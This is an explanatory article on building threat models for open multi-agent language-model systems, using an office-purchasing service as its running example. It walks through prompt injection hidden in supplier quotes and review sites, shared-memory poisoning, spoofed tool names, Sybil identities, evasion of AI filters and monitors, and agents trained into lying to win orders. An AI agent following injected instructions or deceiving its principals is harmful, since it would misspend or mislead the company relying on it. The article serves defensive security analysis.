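# Threat models for open multi-agent systems: building them, checking defences against them and finding their gaps

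## What is a threat model, and when is a system of agents open?

In computer security, a threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what the attackers can do, and what the defenders want to protect. Engineers write one before choosing defences because no defence works against every attack, so they have to decide which attacks matter. A multi-agent system is a set of programs, called agents, that decide and act for a person or organisation and affect one another through messages, shared data or joint decisions. Today a language model usually makes the decisions. A multi-agent system is open if agents with different owners can join and leave while it runs. An open system's threat model is harder to write because nobody can list the participants in advance and any newcomer may be an attacker.

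### The four parts of a threat model

Definitions of the term vary a little. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, which advises people who write Internet standards, define a threat model by the capabilities that defenders assume an attacker has. They give it two jobs: to name the threats of concern, and to rule other threats explicitly out of scope. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, also want to know who the attacker is and why they attack, and which guarantees the system should give under which circumstances. For systems of language-model agents, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a structured review of 197 works, ask for the attacker's starting position and persistence as well. These requirements fit under four headings:

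- **Adversary:** who attacks, and from where. An attacker may start outside the system or already be one of its members.
- **Capabilities:** what the adversary can read, change, forge or control, and for how long.
- **Protected properties:** what must stay true during an attack, such as the secrecy of a price or a limit on spending.
- **Assumptions:** what the defenders take for granted, such as working encryption.

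*FAPI 2.0 Attacker Model* (Fett, 2025) contains all four. It was written for a security standard that governs how one application gets access to a user's data in another. One of its adversaries, the "web attacker", runs ordinary machines on the Internet and can send messages and links but cannot intercept other people's traffic. Another, the "network attacker", controls the whole network, as the owner of a rogue Wi-Fi access point does, and can intercept, block and alter traffic but cannot break encryption without the keys. Attackers may work together in any combination. The model requires, among other properties, that no attacker can reach resources other than their own or log in as another user. It assumes that attackers cannot guess secret keys and that TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, works. If someone found a serious flaw in TLS, Fett notes, a network attacker could compromise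 practically every session.

A defence that works under one set of assumptions may not help under another. Rescorla and Korver assume that the two computers in a conversation are sound, but that the attacker has almost complete control of the line between them and can read, delete, change or forge anything on it. Encryption and digital signatures then provide much of the protection needed, because encryption hides the contents of messages and a signature exposes any forgery or alteration. If one of the two computers is itself hostile, encryption still protects its messages in transit and the signature correctly proves that it sent them, so the defender needs limits on what a properly identified partner may do.

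Rescorla and Korver called protection against this case extraordinarily difficult and left it mostly out of scope, though they thought designers could limit the damage. In *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, Arkko and Farrell (2021) proposed bringing it into scope, arguing that users often need protection from endpoints that are compromised, malicious or simply pursuing other interests. An agent run by an unknown company may be any of these.

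### Open and closed systems

Whether a system is open depends on the answers to three questions:

- **Who may join?** In a closed system the designer picks the members. In an open one, an outsider can enter by meeting some published condition, or no condition at all.
- **Who runs the agents?** One organisation may answer for all of them, or each agent may have a different operator with its own interests.
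- **Does membership change during operation?** Agents may arrive, leave or create further agents while a task is under way.

A fully open multi-agent system is one in which agents run by different parties can join, leave or create others during operation. A coding assistant that starts helper agents is only partly open, because its membership changes but one operator is responsible for all the agents. Five banks that each contribute one permanent agent also form a partly open system, with several operators but a fixed membership.

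Changing membership matters even when nobody attacks. Control theorists Hendrickx and Martin (2017), in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents that each hold a number. At each step two randomly chosen agents replace their numbers with the average of the two. If membership is fixed, the expected variance among $n$ agents shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/n$ per step, and the group converges on one value. Hendrickx and Martin then let each step, with probability $p$, replace a random agent with a newcomer whose number comes from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The group never converges. Its expected variance settles at

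$$\sigma^2\,\frac{2p(n-1)}{p+2n-1},$$

which is close to $p\sigma^2$ in a large group. With 25 agents and one step in twenty a replacement, the leftover disagreement is about 4.9% of $\sigma^2$. That is small, but a proof that the agents end in exact agreement no longer holds.

Attackers can make the effect much worse. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) considers a manager agent that gives the same subtask to $m$ agents, of which at most $f$ are malicious, and has to pick one response. The paper's rule turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning and measures how similar every pair is. It scores each response by its total similarity to the $m - f - 2$ responses nearest to it, and the manager picks the one with the highest score. If honest agents mostly agree with one another, a malicious minority should score badly. In tests with two malicious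 agents in a group of ten, the attacker succeeded on almost no tasks, even when it knew the rule and could see the honest responses. Against other rules, it succeeded on up to 100% of tasks.

They also proved a guarantee. If honest responses stray from the correct answer by at most a small amount $\epsilon$ in similarity, the winning response has a similarity to the correct answer of more than $1 - C^2\epsilon$, where

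$$C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}.$$

For ten agents, $C^2$ is about 10 when $f = 2$ and 25 when $f = 4$. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the guaranteed similarity drops from about 0.80 to 0.50. At $f = 5$ the formula does not apply, because the proof needs $m > 2f + 1$.

In a closed group, $f$ is the designer's judgement about ten known agents, but in an open group an attacker can add malicious agents. Wang and colleagues allow for agents from untrusted third parties but fix $f$ at two, so their guarantee no longer holds if a third malicious agent joins. A higher $f$ would tolerate more, but with eight honest agents the condition fails for every setting of $f$ once seven malicious agents have joined. An attacker can easily register that many if registration is free. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that a claim to tolerate some fraction of malicious agents is incomplete until rules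 on admission and identity determine who counts as a member.

Researchers have hardly studied this problem experimentally. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found that membership was fixed in 42. The other two let agents create a limited number of new agents under a single administrator.

### A purchasing service as an example

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes two published protocols that make it easier to build systems that span more than one company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents pass tasks and results to each other. Each agent advertises its abilities on a machine-readable "agent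 card".

A company might use both to buy office supplies. An employee asks for forty chairs. A coordinator agent searches a public registry for supplier agents, which outside firms run and can add or withdraw at any time. The supplier agents send quotes over A2A. A shared memory stores the quotes, delivery records and notes from earlier orders, and supplier agents can write their own delivery updates to it. The coordinator picks a quote and passes the order to a payment agent, the only agent that can spend money. It can spend up to €5,000 per order through an MCP connection to the company's bank. The company runs the coordinator, the memory and the payment agent. Outsiders run the rest, and those outsiders change from week to week, so the service is open on all three counts.

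A trust boundary is a line across which data, state or authority passes between parties that do not fully trust each other. Four matter most in the purchasing service.

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Registry to coordinator | New supplier agents and their descriptions of themselves | A firm registers under a name close to that of a well-known supplier |
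| Supplier agents to coordinator | Quotes, questions and order details | A quote contains text that the coordinator's model treats as an instruction |
| Supplier agents to shared memory | Delivery updates that later orders rely on | A false record favours one supplier months afterwards |
| Coordinator to payment agent | Authority to spend | A hijacked coordinator orders something that no employee wanted |

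A trust boundary separates the company's own coordinator from its own payment agent because the coordinator constantly receives text from outsiders, which can make its messages to the payment agent unreliable. Yang and colleagues use "trust boundary" more broadly, for everything a defence has to rely on, including authenticated identities and complete logs. Those conditions belong under assumptions.

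Some of these attacks already have counterparts in the protocols. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that MCP software finds servers by name and description rather than by cryptographic proof, so a malicious server with a familiar-looking name can pass for the real one. They also describe the "rug pull", in which an agent or tool behaves well until others depend on it, then changes its behaviour. Even a careful check at the registry would not catch a rug pull, because the behaviour changes only later.

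The company wants to protect four properties:

- **Spending:** the payment agent pays only for orders that an employee requested, and never more than €5,000 for one order.
- **Valid choice:** the coordinator chooses between genuine quotes from independent firms.
- **Confidentiality:** no supplier learns the budget or a rival's quote.
- **Availability:** one badly behaved supplier cannot stop the service for everyone else.

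The less the company trusts its own models, the more strictly it should read the spending property. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), who work for the agent-security company VotalAI, propose not trusting the models at all. By their standard, an agent must be unable to exceed its delegated authority even after an attacker's text has completely taken over its model. A €5,000 limit on orders meets this standard if the bank enforces it, but not if it is only a line in the payment agent's instructions, which the attacker's text can override. Even the bank's limit secures only half of the spending property, because a hijacked agent can still spend €4,999 on worthless goods.

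### Detection, isolation and recovery

Suppose a supplier agent writes in the shared memory that an established supplier has changed its bank account. The company's response has three parts, and any of them can fail while the others work.

Detection is recognising that an attack is under way and, where possible, which agent or message carries it. For example, a monitor might detect that the note about one firm's account came from a different firm's agent. Isolation is cutting off the suspected agent, message, connection or credential so that the harm does not spread. For example, the coordinator stops accepting the supplier's messages and revokes its right to write to the memory. A monitor that mistakenly isolates honest suppliers damages the availability that the company also wants to protect.

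Recovery is undoing what the attack has already changed. The supplier may be gone, but its note is still in the memory, and the coordinator may have copied the false account number into three pending orders. Yang and colleagues write that "containment is not recovery". In their account, recovery means tracing everything that descends from the attack, revoking any authority it passed on, repairing the stored data and then checking that the protected property holds again. They found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment. The earlier a system blocks the attack, the less it has to repair. If a check blocks the note before it reaches the memory, no repair is needed, but if the check runs an hour later, a payment may have to be reversed.

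### Coverage and completeness

Once a company has a threat model, it can check whether at least one defence detects or stops each type of attack the model lists (coverage). It can separately check whether the list contains the attacks that could occur (completeness).

A system can have full coverage but poor completeness. Suppose the company lists three attack types: forged messages, instructions hidden in quotes, and payments above the limit. It requires signatures on all messages, filters the quotes and has the bank enforce the limit. Testers try each attack a hundred times and the defences stop every attempt, so coverage is full.

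Then one firm registers six supplier agents under six company names. The forty chairs the employee wants would cost about €3,600 on the open market. The coordinator collects six quotes, and all of them happen to come from this firm. Five are between €5,200 and €5,900 and the sixth is €4,900, so the coordinator takes the sixth. Every signature is valid, no quote contains a hidden instruction, and the payment is under the cap. The company has overpaid by €1,300 and lost the property of valid choice without triggering an alarm. Adding a fourth row to the list is easy afterwards, but three hundred successful tests did not reveal that the row was missing.

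Published threat models also leave some attackers out. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who can insert content into agents' inputs, poison entries in a knowledge base or publish malicious plugins. It excludes adaptive attackers, who know the judge model and keep refining their inputs against it. Stating which threats are excluded is good practice, and it is one of the two jobs that Rescorla and Korver gave to a threat model. But even a defence that stopped all three kinds of attack would remain untested against an adaptive attacker or a hostile agent that joins as a member. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe their much wider taxonomy as non-exhaustive. In an open system, a list of threats can also go out of date during a run, which is why Yang and colleagues want threat models to cover the attacker's starting point and also track changes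 in membership, communication, stored data and authority.

Fett instead avoids listing concrete threats in the FAPI model, because new kinds of threat have turned up before in protocols as complex as the ones FAPI builds on. Fett grants the attackers broad capabilities and aims to exclude every attack that those capabilities allow, with a formal proof in support. The proof applies to ideal implementations and does not cover a case such as an employee leaking a secret key. With this approach, the lists of capabilities and assumptions have to be complete, and they are shorter and easier to argue about than a list of attacks. For the purchasing service, one entry would be that a single party can register any number of supplier agents. Writing that down would have given the designer a reason to doubt the six quotes before anyone ordered chairs.

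## Who can attack an open system, and from what position?

The firm behind all six chair quotes attacked the purchasing service as a member, because its agents had joined through the registry like everyone else's. Some attackers never join the system. Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions by what the attacker controls when the attack begins.

### Four starting positions

An outsider controls content or services that the system uses but that are outside its boundary. Suppose the coordinator reads a furniture review website before it picks a quote. Whoever runs the website can hide an instruction in a review.

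A user acts through an authorised interface. In the purchasing service, the user could be an employee who orders goods for themselves, or a thief with an employee's password.

A member is an attacker who controls one or more of the participating agents, such as a supplier agent. An attacker can become a member by registering a malicious agent or by taking over an honest one with weak security, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025). An attacker can also impersonate an agent. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that identify an agent only by its place in the workflow. When a call fails and the coordinating program retries it, the program accepts whatever process answers at that place. The paper found this pattern in 52.4% of the recorded runs it examined.

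An infrastructure attacker controls something the other agents share. In the purchasing service, this could be the registry, the shared memory, any monitoring software or the coordinator.

Yang and colleagues note that two attackers in the same position may differ in whether they can alter messages, routing, stored data, membership or delegated authority, and in how long they persist. A supplier agent that can only send quotes has to win each order as it comes, while one that can also write to the shared memory can influence orders months later. An attacker can also move beyond its starting position. If the outsider's hidden instruction takes over the coordinator, the outsider gains much of the power of an infrastructure attacker. The next sections trace such attack paths, using the starting position only as a place to begin.

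Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose further axes for describing an attacker.

| Axis | What it describes | Example in the purchasing service |
|---|---|---|
| Source of intent | Whether a person chose the harmful goal, the agent developed it in training, or both contributed | A supplier orders its agent to lie about stock, or the agent has learned that lying wins orders |
| Delegated autonomy | How much the agent does without human direction | An agent tries new pretexts all night while its owner sleeps |
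| Place in the agent graph | Which agents the attacker can influence, directly or through others | A supplier agent reaches the payment agent only through the coordinator |
| Reach of influence | How far the effects spread | A false quote affects one order, a false delivery record affects many |
| Control over goals | Whether the attacker can set or change what agents are trying to achieve | An employee can state the purpose of an order |
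| Access to shared state | Whether the attacker can read or change stored data | Supplier agents can write delivery updates |

### Attackers nobody sent

The source of intent matters because some harmful agents have no attacker behind them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list "unintentionally misbehaving agents" alongside criminals, states and business rivals. A supplier agent might quote for chairs that do not exist because its owner connected it to an old stock list. Another might do so because its training rewarded it for winning orders, whether or not the chairs arrived. The company loses the same money whether or not anyone meant to cheat it, but the remedy differs. Suspending a dishonest owner may end a fraud, while a badly trained agent needs retraining with a different reward, and other firms may be running copies of it.

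The coordinator often can't tell these cases apart. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can no longer distinguish poor coordination from hostility in open environments, where nobody vouches for a new partner. They cite an experiment with the party game Werewolf, in which some players hide their role and the rest try to expose them. Language-model agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even among competent humans. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown partner as untrusted.

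Security engineers usually assume that all compromised machines are colluding under a single powerful adversary. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest making the same worst-case assumption about agents. They add that a coalition of agents may grow during an attack by winning over or compromising others.

A system built to withstand collusion is also better prepared for some accidental failures. Yang and colleagues point out that agents with the same model, prompt or source of information can make correlated errors without colluding. For example, three suppliers using one faulty price feed will repeat the same error. Assuming collusion may be too pessimistic when broken agents give different wrong answers, because those are easier to outvote than one repeated lie.

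### Crash faults, Byzantine faults and the one-third limit

Distributed computing has long treated both malice and malfunction as faults. An agent with a crash fault stops working and sends nothing more, while one with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including telling different agents different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors.

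Suppose that the registry in the purchasing example has no single owner, and agents run by several firms decide together which suppliers to suspend. Start with three of them. Agent A investigates a complaint and tells B and C either "suspend" or "keep". If A is honest, every honest agent should follow its decision. If A is not, B and C should at least do the same thing as each other. B and C compare notes to check. Now consider two situations:

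- A is honest and tells both of them "suspend". C is malicious and tells B that A said "keep".
- A is malicious. It tells B "suspend" and C "keep", and C truthfully passes on what it heard.

B receives identical messages in both situations, so it has to act identically in both. In the first situation it must follow A and suspend the supplier, so it also suspends the supplier in the second. By the same reasoning, C must follow what A told it and keep the supplier. The two honest agents therefore make opposite decisions, and no better procedure would have prevented this.

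Lamport and colleagues extended this result to larger groups. If some procedure let $3m$ agents withstand $m$ traitors, three agents could each simulate $m$ of them and withstand one traitor, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least $3m+1$ members to withstand $m$ traitors, so fewer than a third may be faulty. When one of four members is a traitor, the group can reach agreement if each recipient passes on what A said and then takes the majority of the three values it holds. Lamport and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to rough agreement, where generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

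Digital signatures change the result. If C cannot forge A's signature, it cannot invent a message from A, and Lamport and colleagues showed that agreement is then possible with any number of traitors. However, agreement on what everybody said does not guarantee a good decision. Suppose ten honest agents vote six to four to keep a supplier, and three malicious agents vote to suspend it. The supplier is suspended by seven votes to six, even though fewer than a quarter of the voters are malicious and every vote carries a valid signature. Lamport and colleagues accepted this because, they argued, neither choice can be called bad when the honest voters are so evenly divided.

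The limit of a third is also stricter than in Wang and colleagues' rule, where a single manager picks the winner and fewer than half the agents can be malicious. The stricter limit applies when the members have to agree with each other without signatures or a manager they all trust.

In an open group, the attacker can change the size of the group. Take ten honest agents and add four malicious ones. Four of fourteen is about 29%, so agreement is still possible. Add a fifth, and five of fifteen is exactly a third, so the guarantee is gone. In general, $h$ honest members can tolerate $s$ malicious ones only if

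$$s < \frac{h+s}{3}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad s < \frac{h}{2}.$$

Even tolerating four traitors requires some care. Lamport and colleagues' algorithm, like Wang and colleagues' rule, needs the maximum number of traitors to be set in advance. A group of ten can allow for at most three, so somebody has to raise the setting as the group grows.

### One attacker with many identities

The calculation is alarming mainly because one attacker could control all five malicious agents. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave this name to one party forging multiple identities. Douceur distinguishes entities, the parties that exist, from identities, which are all that other members can see of them over a network. An identity is often a cryptographic key. Other members can verify that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that two keys have different holders. *Manipulation-resistant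 reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes identities in such systems as "essentially free".

Douceur estimates that if each attacker can hold $g$ identities, a system that tolerates a share $\varphi$ of faulty identities tolerates only a share $\varphi/g$ of faulty entities. For example, if the system tolerates up to a third of identities being faulty and each attacker holds five, it tolerates one faulty entity in fifteen. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because the false identities also increase the total number of identities. In this example, the guarantee fails when one entity in eleven is malicious.

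Inspecting members one at a time does not solve the problem. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, includes in its threat model a swarm of identities that are all individually valid. An attacker can also avoid registering any identities by using one agent to compromise others and act through them. Reid and colleagues count this as a Sybil attack, even though each identity is genuine and belongs to a firm that has lost control of its agent.

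### Leaving a bad record behind

Identities that are easy to create also help an attacker that uses only one at a time. It can cheat, abandon the name and return as a newcomer, a tactic known as whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses how this affects a community that relies on reputation.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who cheat earn nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. At the end of each round, newcomers replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the players. If nobody can change names, almost everyone cooperates, because other players can punish a cheat in the next round. If players can change names whenever they like, a cheat earns 2 and returns under a new name as a newcomer whom everybody trusts.

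Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which in the model means that established players are allowed to cheat them. Starting again then costs more than it gains. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to about

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

or 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. The purchasing service could make newcomers pay by giving them only small orders at first, but then an honest new supplier has to put up with treatment designed for returning cheats.

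A good reputation can itself be worth stealing with. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that customers trust with business worth $v$. It can earn an honest fee $f$ on each euro, or steal a share $\theta$ and restart under a new name at a cost $r$. The market may also require a deposit, or stake, equal to a share $s$ of the business, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. Tying up each euro of stake costs it $a$. Leaving aside the cost of good service, which only makes honesty less attractive, cheating pays better than honesty in the current period if

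$$\bigl[\theta - f - s(1-a)\bigr]\,v > r.$$

Suppose a supplier could keep 80% of the money it handles by cheating, earns 10% by acting honestly, and needs €500 to start again after cheating. Without a stake, cheating brings the larger immediate gain once customers trust the supplier with more than about €714. If the supplier must stake 50% of the money it handles, at a cost of 5 cents for each euro tied up, that threshold rises to about €2,222. But the stake also costs an honest supplier 2.5% of its turnover, a quarter of its fee, and somebody has to establish that a supplier cheated before taking its stake.

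These figures leave out future earnings. A supplier with a valuable name may stay honest well above €714 if a new name would take years to build up. On some registries, a new name can gain a reputation quickly. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries that anyone can join, and versions of it have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues, who found that one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 out of 100. Posting the rating typically cost $0.055, so an attacker with a second identity can use it to give the first one a reputation for a few cents.

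### What admission controls restore, and what they cost

A system without a central authority can ask newcomers to prove that they have resources of their own. Douceur considers a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve and almost none to check. Since the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, an attacker with twenty times that member's computing power can pass as twenty members. The system also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can use the same computers to solve one puzzle after another. Testing everyone at once is nearly impossible in an open system, where agents arrive whenever they like.

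Letting members vouch for newcomers is no safer. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit as many more as it wants.

With an entry fee, anyone who takes a new name must pay, including someone who has just cheated under an old one. Friedman and Resnick found that a single fee works badly when players differ in wealth, because the best fee often keeps out some poorer players and still fails to deter the richest cheats. A fee of €1,000 might keep out a local carpenter but not a fraudster who expects to steal €50,000.

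Verified identity is the stronger remedy. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found the problem solved only where a central authority certifies identities. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying each agent to a legal entity that has passed an identity check, and using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This makes false identities harder to create and gives each agent an accountable owner. But one person can own several legal entities. If the firm with six supplier agents had set up six genuine companies, all six could pass the check, so the registry would also have to verify who controls each company.

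Verifying owners also makes revocation more effective, because a ban can then cover all of an owner's agents, present and future. Withdrawing one agent's credential achieves little if its owner can get another the same day.

One drawback of linking agents to their owners is a loss of privacy. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function if members had to reveal their names. Suppliers usually have less at stake, but if the link is public, competitors could still see who is bidding for what.

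In one compromise, an intermediary gives each person one pseudonym per community. The applicant proves who they are and submits a new cryptographic key in disguised form. The intermediary signs the disguised key, and the applicant removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a key that the intermediary has never seen. The intermediary knows that the person has a pseudonym, but not which one, unless it can guess from the timing. Other members can punish bad behaviour because the person can't replace the pseudonym. The rule would need adjusting for agents, since a company may have good reasons to run several. The system would have to limit votes per owner instead.

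Requiring identity documents also makes a system less open, because somebody must decide which documents count, and firms without them are excluded. Reid and colleagues observe that open environments have no central body with the authority to issue identities to everyone, so coverage will be incomplete. They also warn that agents may attack or capture the identity system itself. Whoever controls it holds an infrastructure position and can admit false members and expel honest ones. It can be easy to overlook that a defence depends on such a system. Douceur noted that one storage network identified machines partly by their Internet addresses, and that a proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have undermined its defence against Sybil attacks.

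### Membership as part of the security state

Yang and colleagues conclude that membership in an open system is part of its security state, the set of facts on which its protection depends at any moment. The system has to track who counts as a member, just as it tracks who holds a password. This is harder when agents can create other agents. If every helper agent gets a vote, one malicious member in a group with ten honest members can reach the limit of five by creating four helpers, without registering anyone. If each verified owner gets only one vote, the attacker would need to control five owners.

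Honest members can cause the same failure by leaving. A group of ten honest and four malicious agents can still reach agreement. If two honest agents leave, four of the remaining twelve are malicious and agreement is no longer guaranteed, although the attacker has done nothing. Hendrickx and Martin note that treating membership as fixed makes sense only when arrivals and departures are rare on the time-scale of the process. A two-second vote can use a list of members drawn up at the start, but a fixed list doesn't suit a supplier's reputation, which builds up over months, during which half of the firms that rated it may have left and several may have returned under other names.

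## How is the list of expected attacks built?

Once the company recognises that a supplier agent may be hostile, someone still has to list the types of attack that the defences should stop. In 1999 Wayne Jansen and Tom Karygiannis wrote an early list for NIST, the US standards agency. It covered mobile agents, which are programs that move between computers as they work. They grouped threats by who attacks whom: an agent attacks the platform that hosts it, a platform attacks an agent, one agent attacks another, or someone else attacks the system.

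These groups still make sense for the purchasing service. A supplier agent that hides an instruction in a quote is attacking another agent, and a cloud provider that alters a supplier's prices is a platform attacking an agent. But the six overpriced chair quotes are hard to classify, because the harm came from all of them together. The coordinator mistook six quotes from one firm for a competitive market.

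Analysts now build their lists from the system's design, the attacker's goals, published attacks, a language model's suggestions, or speculation about what the design would allow. The starting point they choose largely determines which attacks they overlook.

### Starting from a diagram of the system

Security teams often begin by drawing the system. The drawing shows the outside parties, the programs, the data stores, the flows of data between them and the trust boundaries. The team then goes through the elements one at a time, using a scheme from Microsoft called STRIDE, after the initials of six kinds of threat:

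- **Spoofing:** pretending to be someone else.
- **Tampering:** changing data or code without permission.
- **Repudiation:** denying an action that nobody can prove.
- **Information disclosure:** revealing data to someone who should not see it.
- **Denial of service:** making the system unusable for others.
- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining powers that the attacker should not have.

By the usual convention, all six threat types apply to a program. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to an outside party, and only tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to a data store or data flow. The purchasing service has three outside parties (employees, supplier agents and the bank), two programs (the coordinator and the payment agent), two data stores (the registry and the shared memory) and about seven data flows. That gives about 45 questions ($3 \times 2 + 2 \times 6 + 9 \times 3$).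 Many of the answers are uninteresting, but working through the questions makes the team examine the registry and the shared memory as closely as it does the coordinator.

STRIDE predates language-model agents, and critics think this leaves gaps in it. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls it a good starting point that does not explicitly consider how several agents affect one another. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that classical frameworks describe what a system does, such as opening a file or a network connection, and have no natural place for attacks on a model's reasoning. For example, a genuine supplier's quote may contain a hidden instruction that makes the coordinator do the wrong thing, without altering any file or breaking any signature.

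Still, such attacks can fit into the six STRIDE categories once somebody has thought of them. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 categories of threat to the Model Context Protocol and assigns each to a STRIDE category. But an analyst who reads "elevation of privilege" is unlikely to think of a sentence in a quote.

### Adding the layers of an agent system

Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, gives more specific prompts. It divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each.

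| Layer | What it contains | Example in the purchasing service |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The marketplace where agents meet users and each other | False ratings promote a dishonest supplier |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all layers, including AI security agents | A supplier words its quotes to get past an AI filter |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | An attacker feeds the monitor false data |
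| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and the software that runs them | Malicious code enters the coordinator's server |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A compromised software library changes the coordinator's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and retrieval systems | A false delivery record enters the shared memory |
| 1. Foundation models | The language model itself | A hidden trigger makes the model favour one supplier |

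The team assigns each component to a layer, goes through that layer's threats, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a server (layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's database (layer 2), which corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). The team then rates the risks, plans defences, puts them in place and keeps the threat model up to date.

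*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how the two methods compare. It studies AP2, Google's protocol for agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf. In AP2, a signed "mandate" records what the user has authorised. The signature protects the mandate from later changes, but it doesn't protect the catalogue text and messages that the agent reads beforehand. Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to list 48 threats. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which has a language model carry out a STRIDE analysis, on five ways of deploying AP2.

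STRIDE-GPT produced 124 threat scenarios, which together matched 32 of the 48 threats (13 of them only in part) and missed the other 16. Two outside reviewers examined the 16 and, after settling one disagreement, accepted them all as valid and separate. STRIDE-GPT missed four of the seven threats to accountability and four of the ten that manipulate what a mandate means, but only one of the nine in which an attacker misuses someone else's authority. The critics would predict roughly this pattern, because STRIDE was designed for impersonation and stolen authority.

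The result is weaker evidence about human analysts, who might do better or worse than one run of a tool per deployment. The MAESTRO list may be incomplete even though all 124 scenarios matched something on it, because both methods could have missed the same attack. Both methods also relied on the same description of the protocol, which may have made their results agree more than they otherwise would.

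MAESTRO's layers run from the marketplace down to the model, so they are more useful for following an attack through one agent's software than for analysing an attack that involves several agents on the same level. Huang criticises older frameworks for neglecting collusion between agents, yet none of the seven layers' threat lists includes it. Huang describes an attacker who creates fake agents to manipulate a market, but in a separate list of common system designs. An analyst who went through only the layers could miss the six chair quotes.

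### Eight threats to the purchasing service

The table below applies both methods to the purchasing service. The first six rows come from STRIDE, one for each category. The last two come from asking what the supplier agents could do together.

| Threat | Attacker's position | STRIDE category | MAESTRO layer | Property at risk | Visible in one agent alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm registers under a name close to a well-known supplier's | Member | Spoofing | 7 | Valid choice | Yes |
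| A supplier writes a false delivery record about a rival | Member | Tampering | 2 | Valid choice | Yes |
| A supplier denies having agreed to a price | Member | Repudiation | 7 | None of the four | Yes |
| A supplier reads a rival's quote in the shared memory | Member | Information disclosure | 2 | Confidentiality | Yes |
| A supplier sends thousands of revised quotes | Member | Denial of service | 4 | Availability | Yes |
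| A review website hides an instruction to order goods | Outsider | Elevation of privilege | 1 | Spending | Yes |
| One firm sends six quotes through six agents | Member | No clear category | 7 | Valid choice | No |
| Rival suppliers signal to each other in their quotes and take turns to win | Several members | No clear category | None lists it | Valid choice | No |

The repudiation row reveals a gap in the company's list of protected properties, because none of the four requires proof of what a supplier agreed to. The company can therefore use STRIDE's fixed questions to correct that list as well as its list of attacks.

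An analyst who checks one agent at a time will miss the last two threats, because each supplier looks honest on its own. The analyst has to compare agents to see that six of them have one owner, or that three rivals have won in strict rotation for a year.

Aviv and colleagues look for such threats by changing the design and seeing what becomes possible. They treat a deployment as a new type only if it exposes at least one threat that no earlier type does. For example, if a team of smaller agents replaces a single shopping agent, each may take a step that is valid on its own while the combined result exceeds what the user wanted. In the purchasing service, a coordinator could split a €9,000 order into two orders of €4,500. Splitting orders may be a normal part of its job, and the payment agent would correctly find each order below the €5,000 limit, but together they exceed it.

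When a shopping agent buys through a marketplace, it deals with the marketplace, but a seller behind it sets the terms and ships the goods. The mandate then correctly names the marketplace but does not identify the responsible seller.

Sharing tools creates further openings for attack. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a camera shop and its competitor use the same payments platform. The competitor registers a tool with a name very similar to that of the official quote tool. Some requests go to the competitor's tool, which returns correct prices, so nobody notices. But each request contains a live transaction number, which the competitor uses to call a service reserved for handling payment credentials. The service responds because it checks which connection the call came through but not the caller's role. The misdirected requests give the competitor information but no authority,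 and the second call would have nothing useful to act on without a live transaction number.

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a system they built themselves, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. This shows that the attack works under the stated conditions, but not how often real platforms meet those conditions.

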